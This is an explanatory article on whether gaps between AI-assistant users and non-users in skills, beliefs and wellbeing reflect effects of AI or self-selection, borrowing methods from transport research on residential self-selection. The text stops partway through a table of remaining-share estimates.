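# Does AI use change people, or do different people use AI? Self-selection in observational studies of skills, beliefs and wellbeing

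## Why a gap between users and non-users is not an effect

People who live in dense neighbourhoods, with shops and bus stops close by, walk more and drive less than people who live in suburbs. Transport researchers have found this pattern many times, and have spent decades studying whether walkable neighbourhoods make people walk or whether people who like walking move to them. People who use AI assistants, meaning chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, often do worse than non-users on tests of skill, and sometimes better. The two groups also differ in beliefs and wellbeing. Similarly, these differences could arise because AI use changes people or because different people use AI.

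The problem in both cases is *self-selection*, which means that people choose an exposure, such as a neighbourhood or an AI assistant, for reasons that also affect the outcome a researcher is studying. In *residential self-selection*, people choose where to live partly by how they like to travel. A *confounder* affects both the exposure and the outcome, so it can create a gap even when the exposure has no effect. Mokhtarian and Cao (2008), in *Examining the impacts of residential self-selection on travel behavior*, give the example of households too poor to own a car, which may choose a home near good transit and then ride the bus often. They ride because they lack money, and the quality of the service may have little to do with it. *Reverse causation* means that the outcome, or the attitude behind it, leads to the exposure, as when lonely people turn to chatbots for company.

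The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests 15-year-olds for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and its 2025 round covered more than 760,000 students. Schleicher (2026), in *PISA 2025*, reports that students who do not use AI to summarise texts, research a topic or draft assignments outscore those who do by around 20 points in science, or about a year of schooling. This is a *raw gap*, the difference between users and non-users before any adjustment. Schleicher, who directs the OECD's education work, adds that struggling students may be more likely to rely on AI. Hong (2026), in the Fortune article *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down*, wrote that PISA had found "that AI has led to a decline in multiple student skills", but later quoted the OECD's caution that the relationship need not mean harm. PISA tests each student only once,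 so its results alone cannot show that AI use caused a decline.

### How a gap can come from nothing

Suppose a college has 500 weak and 500 strong students. On the final exam, the weak students score 50 and the strong students score 70, and AI has no effect on anyone's score. Weak students find the assignments harder, so 80% of them use AI, compared with 20% of strong students.

| | Weak students (score 50) | Strong students (score 70) | Average score |
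|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 400 | 100 | 54 |
| Non-users | 100 | 400 | 66 |

Users average 54 and non-users 66, but using AI did not lower any student's score. Weak users score the same as weak non-users, and strong users score the same as strong non-users. The 12-point gap comes entirely from the different mix of weak and strong students in the two groups.

The arithmetic has a general form:

raw gap = (users' score with AI − users' score without AI) + (users' score without AI − non-users' score without AI)

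The left-hand bracket is the effect of AI on the people who use it, which is zero here. The right-hand bracket is the difference that would exist between the two groups if nobody had AI, here 54 − 66 = −12. A survey gives researchers only the sum, because nobody observes the score users would have earned without the assistant.

If AI added 5 points to every user's score in this example, users would average 59 and non-users 66, so users would still score 7 points lower even though AI had helped all of them. If AI instead took 5 points away, the gap would grow to 17 points, 5 from the effect of AI and 12 from selection. If the adoption rates were swapped, so that strong students were more likely to use AI, a tool with no effect would appear to add 12 points.

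Adding more students would only narrow the margin of error. With a million of them in the same proportions, the gap would still be 12. PISA's size makes its 20-point estimate precise but does not show what caused the difference.

Comparing like with like helps, but less than one might hope. It removes the gap completely in the invented college because the example states which students are weak and which are strong. Real researchers have to measure that, and their measurements contain errors. If their measure puts one student in five in the wrong group, regardless of AI use, users still trail non-users by about 9 points within each group, so roughly three quarters of the spurious gap remains after the adjustment. Transport researchers have developed better ways of adjusting, such as propensity scores, and ways of estimating what share of a gap remains afterwards, but all these methods depend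 on what researchers were able to measure.

### Four requirements for a causal claim

*Examining the Impacts of Residential Self-Selection on Travel Behavior* (Cao, Mokhtarian and Handy, 2006) lists four kinds of evidence that researchers generally need before they infer a cause: an association, no third factor that explains the association, a cause that comes before its effect, and a mechanism. The later sections apply these four criteria to every study of AI use they cover.

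An association means that the exposure and the outcome go together more than chance would produce. The PISA data easily meet this definition. But a weak association does not rule out a cause. Cao and colleagues point out that an effect can be strong in one subgroup and disappear in the average, or that two opposite effects can cancel out. PISA may contain an example. According to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, a chapter of the full PISA results, students who use AI weekly "to help me learn" score about the same as non-users once family background is taken into account. This could mean that the tool has no effect, that it helps some students and harms others, or that its benefit just makes up for the lower starting point of those who use it.

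The absence of a third cause is harder to establish. An American travel survey of 1995 found that low-income households were likelier to live in dense urban areas and also much likelier to walk, so income could account for both. Mokhtarian and Cao put the general problem as an equation:

TB = f(BE, X) + ε

TB is travel behaviour, BE is the built environment (a neighbourhood's density, shops within reach, transit, streets and parking), X is whatever else the researcher measured, such as income, and ε is everything nobody measured. Ordinary regression estimates the effect of BE correctly only if BE is unrelated to ε. Suppose people who like walking choose walkable neighbourhoods, and nobody measured how much they like walking. The estimated effect of the neighbourhood then includes walking that this preference caused. The same equation describes most surveys of students if TB is a test score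 and BE is AI use.

A cause must come before its effect. Dated records help to check this, but they can also mislead. Cao and colleagues mention households that buy an extra car because they are about to move to the suburbs, so the car comes first even though the move is the reason for it. With chatbots, the order is often unknown. A student whose marks drop in October may start using an assistant in November, and a survey in December will find low marks and heavy use but may not show which came first.

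Self-selection also complicates research on wellbeing. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) examined users of Character.AI, a platform where people chat with bots that play a persona. Overall, heavier use was associated with higher wellbeing, but users who came for companionship reported lower wellbeing, especially if they used the chatbots intensively. People with smaller offline social networks were also more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using the platform. Having little social contact offline can both lower people's wellbeing and lead them to use a chatbot, so this pattern could appear even if the chatbot had no effect. The pattern also doesn't rule out harm, since the chatbot might make lonely people lonelier.

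A mechanism is a reason why the supposed cause should produce the effect. Transport economists have a good one for the effect of neighbourhoods on travel. Where people live changes mainly how much time each way of travelling takes, and they travel more by the ways that take less, such as walking when a shop is five minutes away. For AI, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) draws on the finding from learning science that practice which feels harder often produces more durable learning. An assistant that does the hard part would then take away some of the learning. But an assistant can also explain a concept to a student at midnight, when no teacher is available. Because there are plausible mechanisms for both harm and benefit, a mechanism alone settles very little here.

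### From neighbourhoods to chatbots

The transport vocabulary carries over fairly directly.

| Transport research | Research on AI use |
|---|---|
| Neighbourhood (built environment) | Use of an AI assistant |
| Walking and driving | Skill, beliefs or wellbeing |
| Travel attitudes, such as a liking for walking | Prior ability, motivation, loneliness or outlook |
| Income and car ownership | Income, age and field of study |
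| Choosing a home to suit existing travel habits | Turning to a chatbot because of poor marks or loneliness |

Attitudes give researchers the most trouble, both in studies of travel and in studies of AI use. Mokhtarian and Cao describe several possible orders of events. A liking for walking may lead people both to choose a walkable neighbourhood and to walk more. Walking may instead strengthen the liking, which then influences the next choice of home. People may also come to like walking because they live in a walkable neighbourhood. Or the neighbourhood may affect walking directly, and the liking may hardly matter. *Residential self-selection and the reverse causation hypothesis* uses a panel, a study that measures the same people two or more times, to see whether neighbourhoods change attitudes, in this case people's stated reasons for living there.

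A student who dislikes writing may hand essays to a chatbot, but doing so for two years may also make a student dislike writing. If a researcher asks about the dislike afterwards and adjusts for it, the adjustment could remove part of the effect under study, because AI use may have already changed how the student feels about writing. Adjusting for too little, however, leaves selection in the estimate.

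Chatbot users and non-users differ in age and income. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults conducted in February 2026, found that 49% use chatbots. The figure was 66% among upper-income adults and 41% among lower-income adults, and it fell from 66% of those under 30 to 23% of those aged 65 and over. Outcomes that vary with age or income will therefore differ between users and non-users even if chatbots have no effect. The two groups also differ in outlook, as six in ten non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason for not using chatbots.

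The evidence on grades is closer to the example of the invented college. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) analysed a survey of 634 students at Middlebury College in Vermont, conducted between December 2024 and February 2025. Among students with below-median first-year grades, 68.5% used AI at least occasionally, compared with 54.1% of those above the median. The paper notes that Carvajal and colleagues also found higher adoption among students with lower admission grades. Students earn admission grades before they arrive at university, so that finding helps establish the order of events.

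The Middlebury difference is real but much smaller than the gap between 80% and 20% in the invented example. With the Middlebury rates, the spurious gap in that example shrinks from 12 points to about 3. Selection on grades alone, at that strength, would make a useless tool look only mildly harmful. Middlebury is a selective college, however, and selection could be stronger in a population with a wider spread of ability.

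In PISA, however, some of the self-selection ought to raise frequent AI users' scores. The OECD found that students who never use AI for schoolwork tend to come from poorer families, while frequent users tend to come from better-off ones and to report more curiosity. Yet *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star, says that students who never use AI to draft texts scored 509 in science and those who do so almost every day scored 481, a 28-point difference after adjustment for family background. Family background is therefore a poor explanation of the gap. If selection is behind it, the more likely cause is prior attainment, a dislike of writing, or something else that PISA's adjustment leaves out.

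The gap also changes sign from country to country. Schleicher reports deficits of 29 points in Canada and 36 in New Zealand for students who regularly use AI to draft assignments, but advantages of 24 points in Thailand and 21 in Macao. An effect that was the same everywhere could not produce both results. They could come from differences in who takes up AI or in what students do with it.

### Where the parallel is weak

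People move house rarely and on a known date, so a researcher can compare the months before a move with the months after. But they may choose whether to use an assistant many times a day. In the Pew survey, 12% of American adults used chatbots several times a day and a further 4% almost constantly. The same student may ask for help with a problem set that looks hopeless and do the easy one alone. Selection then happens task by task within one person, and a measure of that person's general ability will miss it.

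Moving is also expensive, and rents and shortages restrict people's choices, so some end up in places that do not suit them. Cao and colleagues describe somebody with a car-centred life who moves to a dense neighbourhood, perhaps for financial reasons, and probably will not travel like the neighbours who wanted to be there. Such mismatches let researchers separate the effect of the place from that of the preference. They are rarer with chatbots. At Middlebury, 88.1% of AI users used the free version of ChatGPT, so cost keeps few students from an assistant they want, and those who don't want one can mostly avoid it. Preference and exposure are probably more closely correlated for AI than for housing, which would make the selection problem worse.

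The low cost of chatbots also makes random assignment easier. Cao and colleagues rule out randomly assigning homes as too expensive, ethically doubtful or politically impossible, but a researcher can give a chatbot to a randomly chosen half of a class and withhold it from the rest.

"Uses AI" covers very different activities, unlike living in a neighbourhood, which exposes all residents to roughly the same surroundings. The *manner of use* is what a person has the assistant do, for example give an answer, give a hint or check an attempt. Contractor and Reyes found that 85.1% of student users had AI explain concepts and 79.1% had it summarise texts. Most of the other students and college instructors they asked said that AI works with the student when it explains concepts, but does the work for the student when it summarises texts. People choose how they use AI as well as how much. Fan points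 out that this holds even when a researcher controls access, because a student can use a hint-giving assistant passively or check an answer-giving one with care.

The Middlebury students were describing the assistants of the winter of 2024–25, and a gap measured then may not hold for later models. The groups being compared also change. Only 9.4% of Middlebury students had taken up AI for academic work before the spring of 2023, but 82.7% had by the autumn of 2024. Users were a small group of early adopters at the first date and most of the student body at the second, so the raw gap could shrink, grow or reverse between the two even if AI's effect on each student stayed the same.

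## Four views of what such gaps mean

Transport researchers agree that people in dense neighbourhoods drive less but disagree about why. Some think the residents were different before they moved in. Others think the neighbourhood changes how people travel, and some of these add that it also changes how people want to travel. Still others argue that a neighbourhood affects travel partly by attracting the people it suits, so adjusting for self-selection removes part of the effect. All four views have counterparts in the study of AI.

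### The people were different to begin with

Kitamura, Mokhtarian and Laidet (1997), in *A Micro-Analysis of Land Use and Travel in Five Neighborhoods*, studied residents of five areas around San Francisco. Density, access to transit, a mix of shops and homes, and even pavements were still associated with how people travelled after the researchers allowed for socio-economic differences. They then condensed residents' responses to 39 statements about city life into eight attitudes, including liking transit and feeling short of time. These attitudes explained more of the variation in travel than the neighbourhoods did. They concluded that denser, more mixed neighbourhoods may not change travel much unless residents' attitudes change too.

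Using data from the same project, Bagley and Mokhtarian (2002) estimated nine equations together in *The impact of residential neighborhood type on travel behavior*. This let attitudes affect the choice of neighbourhood and travel affect attitudes, whereas an ordinary regression lets influence run only from neighbourhood to travel. They included neighbourhood type in every travel equation, but it had no statistically significant effect on driving or on walking and cycling. Its only significant effect was on transit use. Contrary to the stereotype, people in more suburban surroundings travelled more miles by transit, probably because many suburban residents in the sample used the regional railway.

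Travel did predict neighbourhood type in Bagley and Mokhtarian's model. This year's mileage cannot have caused a move made years ago, so they treated mileage as a sign of how much a person was already inclined to travel by each means before the move. People then choose homes that suit that inclination.

They had surveyed everyone only once, and they thought it unlikely that earlier attitudes explained everything. For example, someone who loves driving may reluctantly give up the car if they live where parking is scarce and expensive.

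Næss (2014), in *Tempest in a teapot*, adds that planners cannot do much about residents' attitudes or incomes. They need to know whether the neighbourhood has a worthwhile effect, and it matters little whether something else has a larger one. A design that cut everyone's driving by a tenth could be worth building even if a liking for cars explained far more of the differences in driving between residents.

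Schleicher points to selection when he suggests that struggling students may be more likely to rely on chatbots. Selection can also make users look better. Fan, Bühler, Bueno and Kasneci (2026) found that tools designed to support learning attract students who already have more support. Chatbots that write homework could therefore look harmful and chatbots that tutor helpful, even if neither had any effect.

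But anyone who explains a gap this way should be able to name the prior difference that produced it. Kitamura and colleagues could name the attitudes. Family background does not explain PISA's gap, so people who hold this view would need to name a different prior difference.

### The exposure acts on people

Most cities still have more jobs, shops and services near the centre than at the edge. Næss argues that people who live far out must travel further to reach them, whatever their attitudes. Dense areas have more customers near each shop, so they support more local shops, and residents can walk for more of their trips. He writes that people may prefer cars to buses, but few prefer long drives to short ones.

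He tested this in Copenhagen and Hangzhou by separating residents whose homes suited their travel preferences from those whose homes did not. The mismatched residents were suburbanites who wanted to be near transit, shops or work, and inner-city residents who did not care about these things. If preferences were the main cause of the gap, the mismatched suburbanites should have driven less than the mismatched inner-city residents, but in both cities they drove more. But the difference between suburb and centre was larger among people whose homes suited their preferences, so preferences also mattered.

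Many transport researchers hold this mixed position. *Reaction to the paper Tempest in a Teapot* (Van Wee and Boarnet, 2014) cites the US National Research Council's 2009 conclusion that most of the evidence pointed to a causal link between land use and travel. In *Residential choice, the built environment, and nonwork travel*, Chatman (2009) found that most of the Californian households he surveyed had considered travel when choosing a neighbourhood, but that this did little to bias estimates of the neighbourhood's effect. Estimates of the bias vary widely. *What do residential lotteries show us about transportation choices?* (Millard-Ball, West and colleagues, 2022) notes that correcting for self-selection can cut the estimated effect of density on driving by half or more.

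Researchers who think AI changes its users disagree about the direction of the change. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some high-school students a GPT-4 tutor, and Fan reports that these students did better in practice but worse on a later exam without it. In a trial by Contractor and Reyes, who also surveyed Middlebury, access to an assistant raised students' scores on a test they took without it.

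Researchers disagree partly because they measure different things. Fan separates the work a person produces with an assistant from *unassisted skill*, meaning performance after the AI is taken away. In trials, AI reliably improves the work, but its effects on unassisted skill range from clearly negative to clearly positive. A researcher who says AI helps and one who says it erodes skill may therefore both be right.

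In wellbeing research, this view implies that companion chatbots cause some of the loneliness of their heaviest users, for example by taking up time they would have spent with friends. The Character.AI results fit this view as well as the view that heavy users were already different.

### The exposure changes what people want

If a neighbourhood can change how people feel about walking, then adjusting for those feelings may hide part of what it does. Mokhtarian and Cao show the difference with two versions of their equation, in which AT stands for attitudes:

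TB = f(BE(AT), X) + ε(AT)

TB = f(BE, X) + ε(AT(BE))

In the upper version, attitudes influence where people live, BE(AT), and also affect travel directly, which is ordinary self-selection. In the lower version, where people live shapes their attitudes, AT(BE), so some of the influence of attitudes on travel is an indirect effect of the neighbourhood.

Suppose that residents of a walkable town walk an average of 5.4 km a week, and residents of a car-dependent town 2.8 km. In the walkable town, 60% of residents like walking, compared with 20% in the car-dependent town. In both towns, people who like walking walk 4 km a week more than people who do not. People with the same attitude to walking walk 1 km a week more in the walkable town.

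The raw gap is 2.6 km, and comparing people with the same attitude reduces it to 1 km. If the 60% already liked walking when they arrived, the town's effect is 1 km. But if both towns began with similar people, 20% of whom liked walking, and living in the walkable town led the rest of the 60% to like it, the town caused the whole 2.6 km and the adjustment wrongly removes 1.6 km of its effect. A single survey would produce the same numbers in both cases.

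Lin, Wang and Guan (2017), in *The built environment, travel attitude, and travel behavior*, call this second process *residential determination*. They studied households in Beijing, where not everyone can choose a home freely. Employers allocate some Chinese housing, as Cao (2014) explains in *Residential self-selection in the relationships between the built environment and travel behavior*. Lin and colleagues found that neighbourhood and attitudes influenced each other among people who had a choice, while the neighbourhood influenced attitudes among those without much choice. They argue that researchers who ignore residential determination can overstate self-selection and understate the effect of the neighbourhood.

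Van Wee, De Vos and Maat, in *Impacts of the built environment and travel behaviour on attitudes*, draw on social psychology to explain how a place could change people's attitudes, either directly or through the travel it encourages. Næss compares the process to Aesop's fox, who stopped wanting the grapes he could not reach. Bagley and Mokhtarian also found signs of change, since people who drove more liked driving more, but they found no effect of the neighbourhood itself on attitudes. Van Wee and Boarnet accept that experience shapes attitudes but doubt that it explains them entirely, and they think nobody yet knows how strong the influence is.

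The equivalent claim about AI is that using it makes people rely on it more. Students who hand over the hard parts of an assignment to AI get less practice at them, find the next assignment harder, and so have more reason to hand that over too. They may also lose confidence, and adjusting for confidence would hide some of the harm, as with the dislike of writing described earlier.

The evidence that Aysa Fan reviews supports only the first steps of this account. Yizhou Fan and colleagues found in 2025 that students who wrote essays with ChatGPT monitored their own work less, which they called "metacognitive laziness". But these students were no less motivated than the others, and one trial cannot show whether a habit builds up over years. Aysa Fan recommends testing unassisted skill before and after a period of use, and following students across several courses or semesters. Researchers can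 safely adjust for a test taken before the first use, because AI cannot yet have affected it.

### Sorting is part of the effect

In the 1990s, American planners promoted neighbourhoods built around walking and transit. Critics replied that these neighbourhoods would attract people who already drove less, and that the design itself had almost no effect. *Access to Choice* (Levine, 1999) argued that the critics had misread their evidence. Local rules across much of the United States limit density, keep shops apart from homes and require plenty of parking, so some people who would rather drive less cannot find a suitable home.

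Levine gives the example of an elderly household that can drive but would prefer not to. If no neighbourhood has good transit, the household has to depend on a car. If the rules allow developers to build a neighbourhood with good transit, the household can move there and drive less. This is self-selection, but the household still drives less because somebody built the neighbourhood. Levine therefore wanted planners to hope for as much self-selection as possible.

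In *Rethinking Accessibility and Jobs-Housing Balance* (1998), Levine also argued that housing near suburban jobs might not relieve congestion but would still give people more choice, especially those on low and moderate incomes.

Næss makes a related argument. If location made no difference to travel, people who like walking would have no reason to prefer the inner city, so their choice to live there is evidence that location affects travel. They might be mistaken about what the inner city offers, but Næss thinks this is unlikely on a large scale, because people can compare their present home with earlier ones and with those of friends and colleagues.

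Van Wee and Boarnet agree with this argument but still think self-selection can mislead planners. A new railway line through an existing car-oriented suburb will mostly serve people who chose to live there without one. A forecast based on people who already live near stations will therefore overestimate how many of the suburb's residents take the train. For new housing, much depends on whether there is a shortage of walkable neighbourhoods. Bagley and Mokhtarian cite a study in Portland, Oregon, which suggests that demand for them may be limited. Many residents wanted features of both car-oriented and walkable neighbourhoods, but would pay more for garages and larger homes than for nearby shops and transit.

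*Response to Van Wee and Boarnet* (Næss, 2014) describes three remaining disagreements. Van Wee and Boarnet expect studies that ignore travel attitudes to be less accurate where households can more freely choose homes that suit those attitudes. Næss replies that age, income and similar measures probably capture much of this sorting, and that the influence of neighbourhoods on attitudes may offset the rest. Van Wee and Boarnet also want estimates good enough to weigh the costs and benefits of a plan, but Næss thinks that applying an estimate from Copenhagen to Helsinki introduces more error than ignoring travel attitudes does. He rejects their suggestion that cities should build car-oriented areas for people who want them, because these areas harm other people through emissions, lost farmland and poorer bus services.

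Chatman (2014), in *Estimating the effect of land use and transportation planning on travel patterns*, questions the *average treatment effect*, which most of these researchers are trying to estimate. It is the mean change in outcome if a randomly chosen person were moved from unexposed to exposed. It is a good guide for everyone only if everyone responds in roughly the same way. People with strong preferences may respond more than others, or less, as when someone who loves ice cream keeps buying it after the price rises.

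Suppose living near a station adds ten train trips a month for people who like trains and one for everybody else, and that 20% of a region's people like trains. The average effect across the region is 2.8 trips. If a developer builds flats beside a station and 80% of the people who move in like trains, the effect is 8.2 trips per resident. If the region instead builds a station in a suburb where only 5% like trains, the effect is about 1.5. The regional average is therefore wrong for both projects. Chatman calls sorting "the name of the game" and suggests that an estimate with no adjustment for self-selection may be better for some forecasts.

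Fan makes a similar argument about AI. She separates the assigned interface, which is how a researcher or company sets up the assistant, from the thinking a person does while using it. The interface may give answers, offer hints, or comment on or evaluate a student's attempt. The thinking includes planning, producing the work, monitoring progress, checking and correcting, and a person may do some of these and leave the rest to the assistant. Being in charge of a task is also different from doing the thinking, since students can choose every topic and approve every paragraph while leaving the reasoning to the assistant.

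In the studies Fan reviews, people's unassisted skill varies with the kind of help they received or with how much of the work they did themselves. Doing more of it is not always better. In a trial by Alsaiari and colleagues (2026), students who received only prompts to reflect revised their work less often than students who received direct feedback.

Fan shares Chatman's concern about which people studies average together. She distinguishes people who already have a skill and use AI to apply it from people who are still learning it. The same person can be in both positions, like an experienced programmer working with an unfamiliar code library. Records of chatbot use come mostly from skilled work, whereas most trials test students, so a result from one group may not hold for the other.

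She acknowledges a weakness in her argument. Three of the experiments she reviews randomly assigned the kind of help, but none randomly assigned who did the thinking. Stronger or more motivated students may be the ones who ask for explanations, so self-selection is also a problem when researchers compare ways of using AI.

The parallel with Levine is also limited, because his elderly household gets what it wants when it moves, while a student who wants both to finish an essay quickly and to learn to write may choose a way of using AI that helps only with finishing quickly.

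### Where the views part

| | The people were different | The exposure acts on people | The exposure changes preferences | Sorting is part of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do measured differences explain the gap? | Yes, if researchers measured the right ones | Only partly | They seem to, but the exposure caused some of them | Often, but adjusting for them can remove part of the effect |
| Which came first? | The preference or ability | The exposure | Each influences the other | The preference, which the exposure lets people act on |
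| Does a gap appear when people did not choose the exposure? | No | Yes | Yes, and it may grow as preferences change | Yes, but its size depends on who they are |
| Does one average effect mean anything? | Yes, and it is close to zero | Yes | Yes, if the study lasts long enough | Only for the group it came from |

Adjusting for measured differences is the easiest test but the least decisive. If the gap shrinks, people may have differed from the start, or the exposure may have changed them, as in the example of the two towns. Records from before the exposure can help show which happened. Bagley and Mokhtarian wanted a survey that would follow households through a move and for some time afterwards, since attitudes may take a while to adjust.

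Self-selection is a weaker explanation when people did not choose their exposure. San Francisco allocates some below-market homes by lottery, and the odds are so low that households apply to almost any building. Millard-Ball and colleagues found that winners' homes affected their travel, and that those in buildings with more parking owned more cars and drove more. This is strong evidence against the claim that travel differs only because the residents do. Chatman's argument still applies, because lottery winners may respond differently from people who move to a neighbourhood for its trains.

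Participants in AI trials still choose how to use the assistant, so Fan proposes randomly assigning different kinds of help and then using the conversation records to see which parts of the thinking each person did. If she and Chatman are right, the average from such a trial reflects who took part and how they used the assistant. A school trying to predict the effect on its own students would also need to know how many are beginners and what they ask the assistant to do.

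## How transport researchers adjust for measured preferences

Researchers can simply ask people whether they chose a neighbourhood because of how they like to travel. Of 90 residents Hammond questioned at Century Wharf, in Cardiff, 18% had decided how they would commute before they chose a home, and 39% had decided both at once. In Austin, Texas, Handy and Clifton held group discussions with some of the people they had surveyed, and concluded that those who can walk to a shop have that option partly because they wanted it. Mokhtarian, Cao and Handy describe both studies in a longer review.

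Interviews can reveal how people reach a decision, but Mokhtarian and Cao list four biases that affect the answers. *Memory* is unreliable because people recalling what they wanted before a move have since got used to the new place. *Consistency* can distort answers when an interviewer asks about behaviour first, since someone who has just admitted to driving everywhere may then say they like driving. *Saliency* means that people dwell on whatever the questions bring to mind, so an interview about walking can make walking seem a bigger reason for the move than it was. *Social desirability* leads people to give the answer they think the researcher wants or society approves of. Written questionnaires have the same biases, but in an interview the interviewer's tone and body language can make most of them worse.

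These biases also apply to surveys about AI. PISA relies on students' own reports to identify those who use AI "to help me learn", and a 15-year-old filling in a form at school may prefer that answer to a less flattering one.

Even accurate answers would not show how much of a gap comes from the preferences people describe. Two neighbours may both say they moved somewhere to walk more, but neither can say how far they would have walked if they had moved elsewhere.

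### Adding attitudes to the equation

Most researchers therefore measure attitudes in a survey and include them in the analysis, a method called *statistical control*. The equation for travel then becomes:

TB = f(BE, AT, X) + ξ

The symbols mean the same as before, but attitudes (AT) are no longer part of the unmeasured term, which is now ξ. The researcher therefore compares people who have the same attitudes but live in different places. If the neighbourhood no longer predicts travel, the natural conclusion is that attitudes produced the gap. If it still predicts travel, the neighbourhood seems to have an effect of its own.

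The conclusion depends heavily on which attitudes the researchers measured. Cao, Handy and Mokhtarian analysed the Austin survey, which had asked people whether they wanted shops within walking distance when looking for a home. Of the factors they tested, this preference mattered most for how often people walked to shops, though the character of the local shopping area mattered too. People's perceptions of their neighbourhood also predicted how often they strolled. But the survey had not asked whether people liked strolling, so the researchers may have attributed to the neighbourhood walks that keen strollers would have taken anywhere.

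The same three researchers then surveyed 1,682 people in Northern California about more than 12 kinds of residential preference and travel attitude. After they adjusted for these, neighbourhood features still predicted how often people walked to shops. But those features no longer predicted miles driven or the number of cars people owned once the analysis included people's preferences for the same features.

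A feature can drop out in this way because it has no effect, or because it is too closely correlated with the preference for it. If nearly everyone who wants a large parking space has one, and nearly everyone who does not care lacks one, a regression could barely separate the effect of the space from the effect of wanting it. The information needed to separate them comes from people who do not have what they want.

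### Residents whose homes do not suit them

Schwanen and Mokhtarian (2004), in *The Extent and Determinants of Dissonance between Actual and Preferred Residential Neighborhood*, found that nearly a quarter of 1,358 commuters in the San Francisco Bay Area lived in a type of neighbourhood that did not match their preferences. Researchers can compare these mismatched residents with matched residents of the same neighbourhood and with matched residents of the type they would prefer. If mismatched residents travel like their matched neighbours, the place seems to matter more, and if they travel like people in their preferred type of neighbourhood, their preferences seem to matter more.

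Mokhtarian and Cao report that suburban residents in the Bay Area travelled in much the same way whether or not the suburb suited them. City residents who would rather have lived in a suburb used cars more than contented city residents, but less than contented suburban ones. People who like driving can usually still drive in a city, but people who want to walk to the shops cannot do so in a suburb that has none nearby. These findings suggest that planners cannot rely on a change in attitudes alone to reduce driving.

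Frank and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Atlanta. Residents of walkable areas drove similar amounts whatever their preferences, but in less walkable areas, people who would have liked a walkable neighbourhood drove less than people who would not. Both research teams reduced residents' preferences to a single measure, which may partly explain why their results differ. In both regions, where people lived had some effect on driving, as Næss also found in Copenhagen and Hangzhou.

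The equivalent comparison for AI would need students who dislike chatbots but take a course that requires one, and students who want a chatbot but attend a college that blocks it. If the reluctant users scored like willing users, that would suggest that using the tool affects scores, whereas if they scored like people who avoid AI, that would suggest that the gap between users and non-users comes from differences between the students themselves.

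### Comparing people with the same chance of exposure

Researchers using statistical control model the outcome, so they try to list everything that affects travel. They can instead model the choice by using a *propensity score*, which is a person's estimated probability of being exposed, given their measured characteristics. In transport research, exposure usually means living in an urban neighbourhood.

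To see how the method works, we can return to the invented college of 500 weak and 500 strong students, and suppose this time that AI lowers every user's score by 3 points.

| | Weak students | Strong students | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 400, scoring 47 | 100, scoring 67 | 51 |
| Non-users | 100, scoring 50 | 400, scoring 70 | 66 |

The raw gap is −15 points, of which −3 is the effect of AI and −12 is selection.

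The researcher first estimates each person's probability of exposure, usually with a logit or probit model, a regression that predicts a yes-or-no outcome. A transport researcher would predict urban residence from variables such as income, household type and attitudes. At the college only ability matters, so the probability is 0.8 for every weak student and 0.2 for every strong one. The model only has to predict well, so some of its variables can overlap or not be significant on their own.

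The researcher then groups people with similar scores, by stratification or by matching. *Stratification* sorts everyone into bands by score, often five of equal size, though two are enough for the college. *Matching* pairs each exposed person with an unexposed person who has nearly the same score, and drops people without a close enough partner. Cao, Xu and Fan allowed partners' scores to differ by no more than 0.01. At the college, all 100 strong users would find partners, but only 100 of the 400 weak users would, because there are only 100 weak non-users. Matching would therefore discard 300 of the 500 users. Stratification keeps everybody, but people within a wide band may still differ.

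Next comes a check that the groups are now alike, or *balanced*, on each measured characteristic. A common measure is the standardised difference:

d = 100 × (mean of exposed − mean of unexposed) / √((variance of exposed + variance of unexposed) / 2)

Before matching, 80% of the college's users and 20% of its non-users are weak students, a standardised difference of 150%. After matching, half of each group is weak and the difference is zero. Epidemiologists usually accept a standardised difference under 10%.

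The researcher then compares outcomes within each stratum. Weak users score 47 and weak non-users 50, while strong users score 67 and strong non-users 70. The difference is −3 in both strata, so the average is also −3, which is the true effect. This works because people with the same propensity score were equally likely to be exposed, so which of them were exposed is almost random, provided that the score includes everything relevant.

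When an effect varies between strata, the overall estimate depends on how researchers weight them. Suppose AI use lowers weak students' scores by 5 points and strong students' by 1, and weak students are half of all students but 80% of AI users. Weighting the strata by their shares of all students gives −3, the average treatment effect. Weighting by their shares of users gives −4.2, the average effect on people who use AI. The first number is more relevant to a college considering giving every student a chatbot, and the second to one considering a ban. Mokhtarian and van Herick (2016), in *Quantifying residential self-selection effects*, prefer the average treatment effect for land-use policy, because if cities built walkable neighbourhoods on a large scale, many of the people who ended up living in them would not have sought them out.

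### The remaining share

Nearly all of the 38 studies that Mokhtarian and Cao reviewed with Handy found a statistically significant effect of the neighbourhood after adjusting for self-selection, by these methods or others. But the researchers who ran them rarely checked whether the effect was large enough to matter in practice. A survey of several thousand people can detect an effect too small to justify rebuilding a street.

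The *remaining share* is one way to express the size:

remaining share = difference after adjustment / raw gap

At the college, the remaining share is 3/15, or 20%, and the other 80% is selection. Mokhtarian and van Herick call the remaining share the built environment proportion, and also write it as the effect of the environment divided by the sum of the effects of the environment and attitudes. Some researchers instead report how much ignoring self-selection overstates the effect of the environment. Cao reported an overstatement of 64% for the effect of neighbourhoods on walking to shops, which is equivalent to a remaining share of 61%, because 1/1.64 is 0.61.

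The remaining share does not measure the size of the effect. If the college's students took up AI at the rates found at Middlebury, where weaker students were only somewhat more likely to use it, the raw gap would be about 6 points. Each user would still lose 3 points from using AI, but the remaining share would be about 50%.

The share also stops making sense when exposure and selection have opposite effects. In the earlier case where AI added 5 points but users still trailed by 7, the remaining share would be −71%. Mokhtarian and van Herick think this is unlikely in transport because, for example, city residents would have to want to drive less than suburban residents but actually drive more. It is quite plausible for AI, because struggling students may turn to a tool that helps them. AI studies that report a remaining share should therefore also report the adjusted difference in points.

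### Why estimates run from 34% to 98%

Mokhtarian and van Herick found ten analyses in seven studies that calculated a remaining share. Three of the studies used sample-selection models, which are meant to account for unmeasured preferences, and the other four used propensity scores.

| Where and when | Method | Outcome | Remaining share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern California, 2003 | Stratification | Strolling | 86% |
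| Northern California, 2003 | Stratification | Walking to shops | 61% |
| Northern California, 2003 | Matching | Miles driven | 75% |
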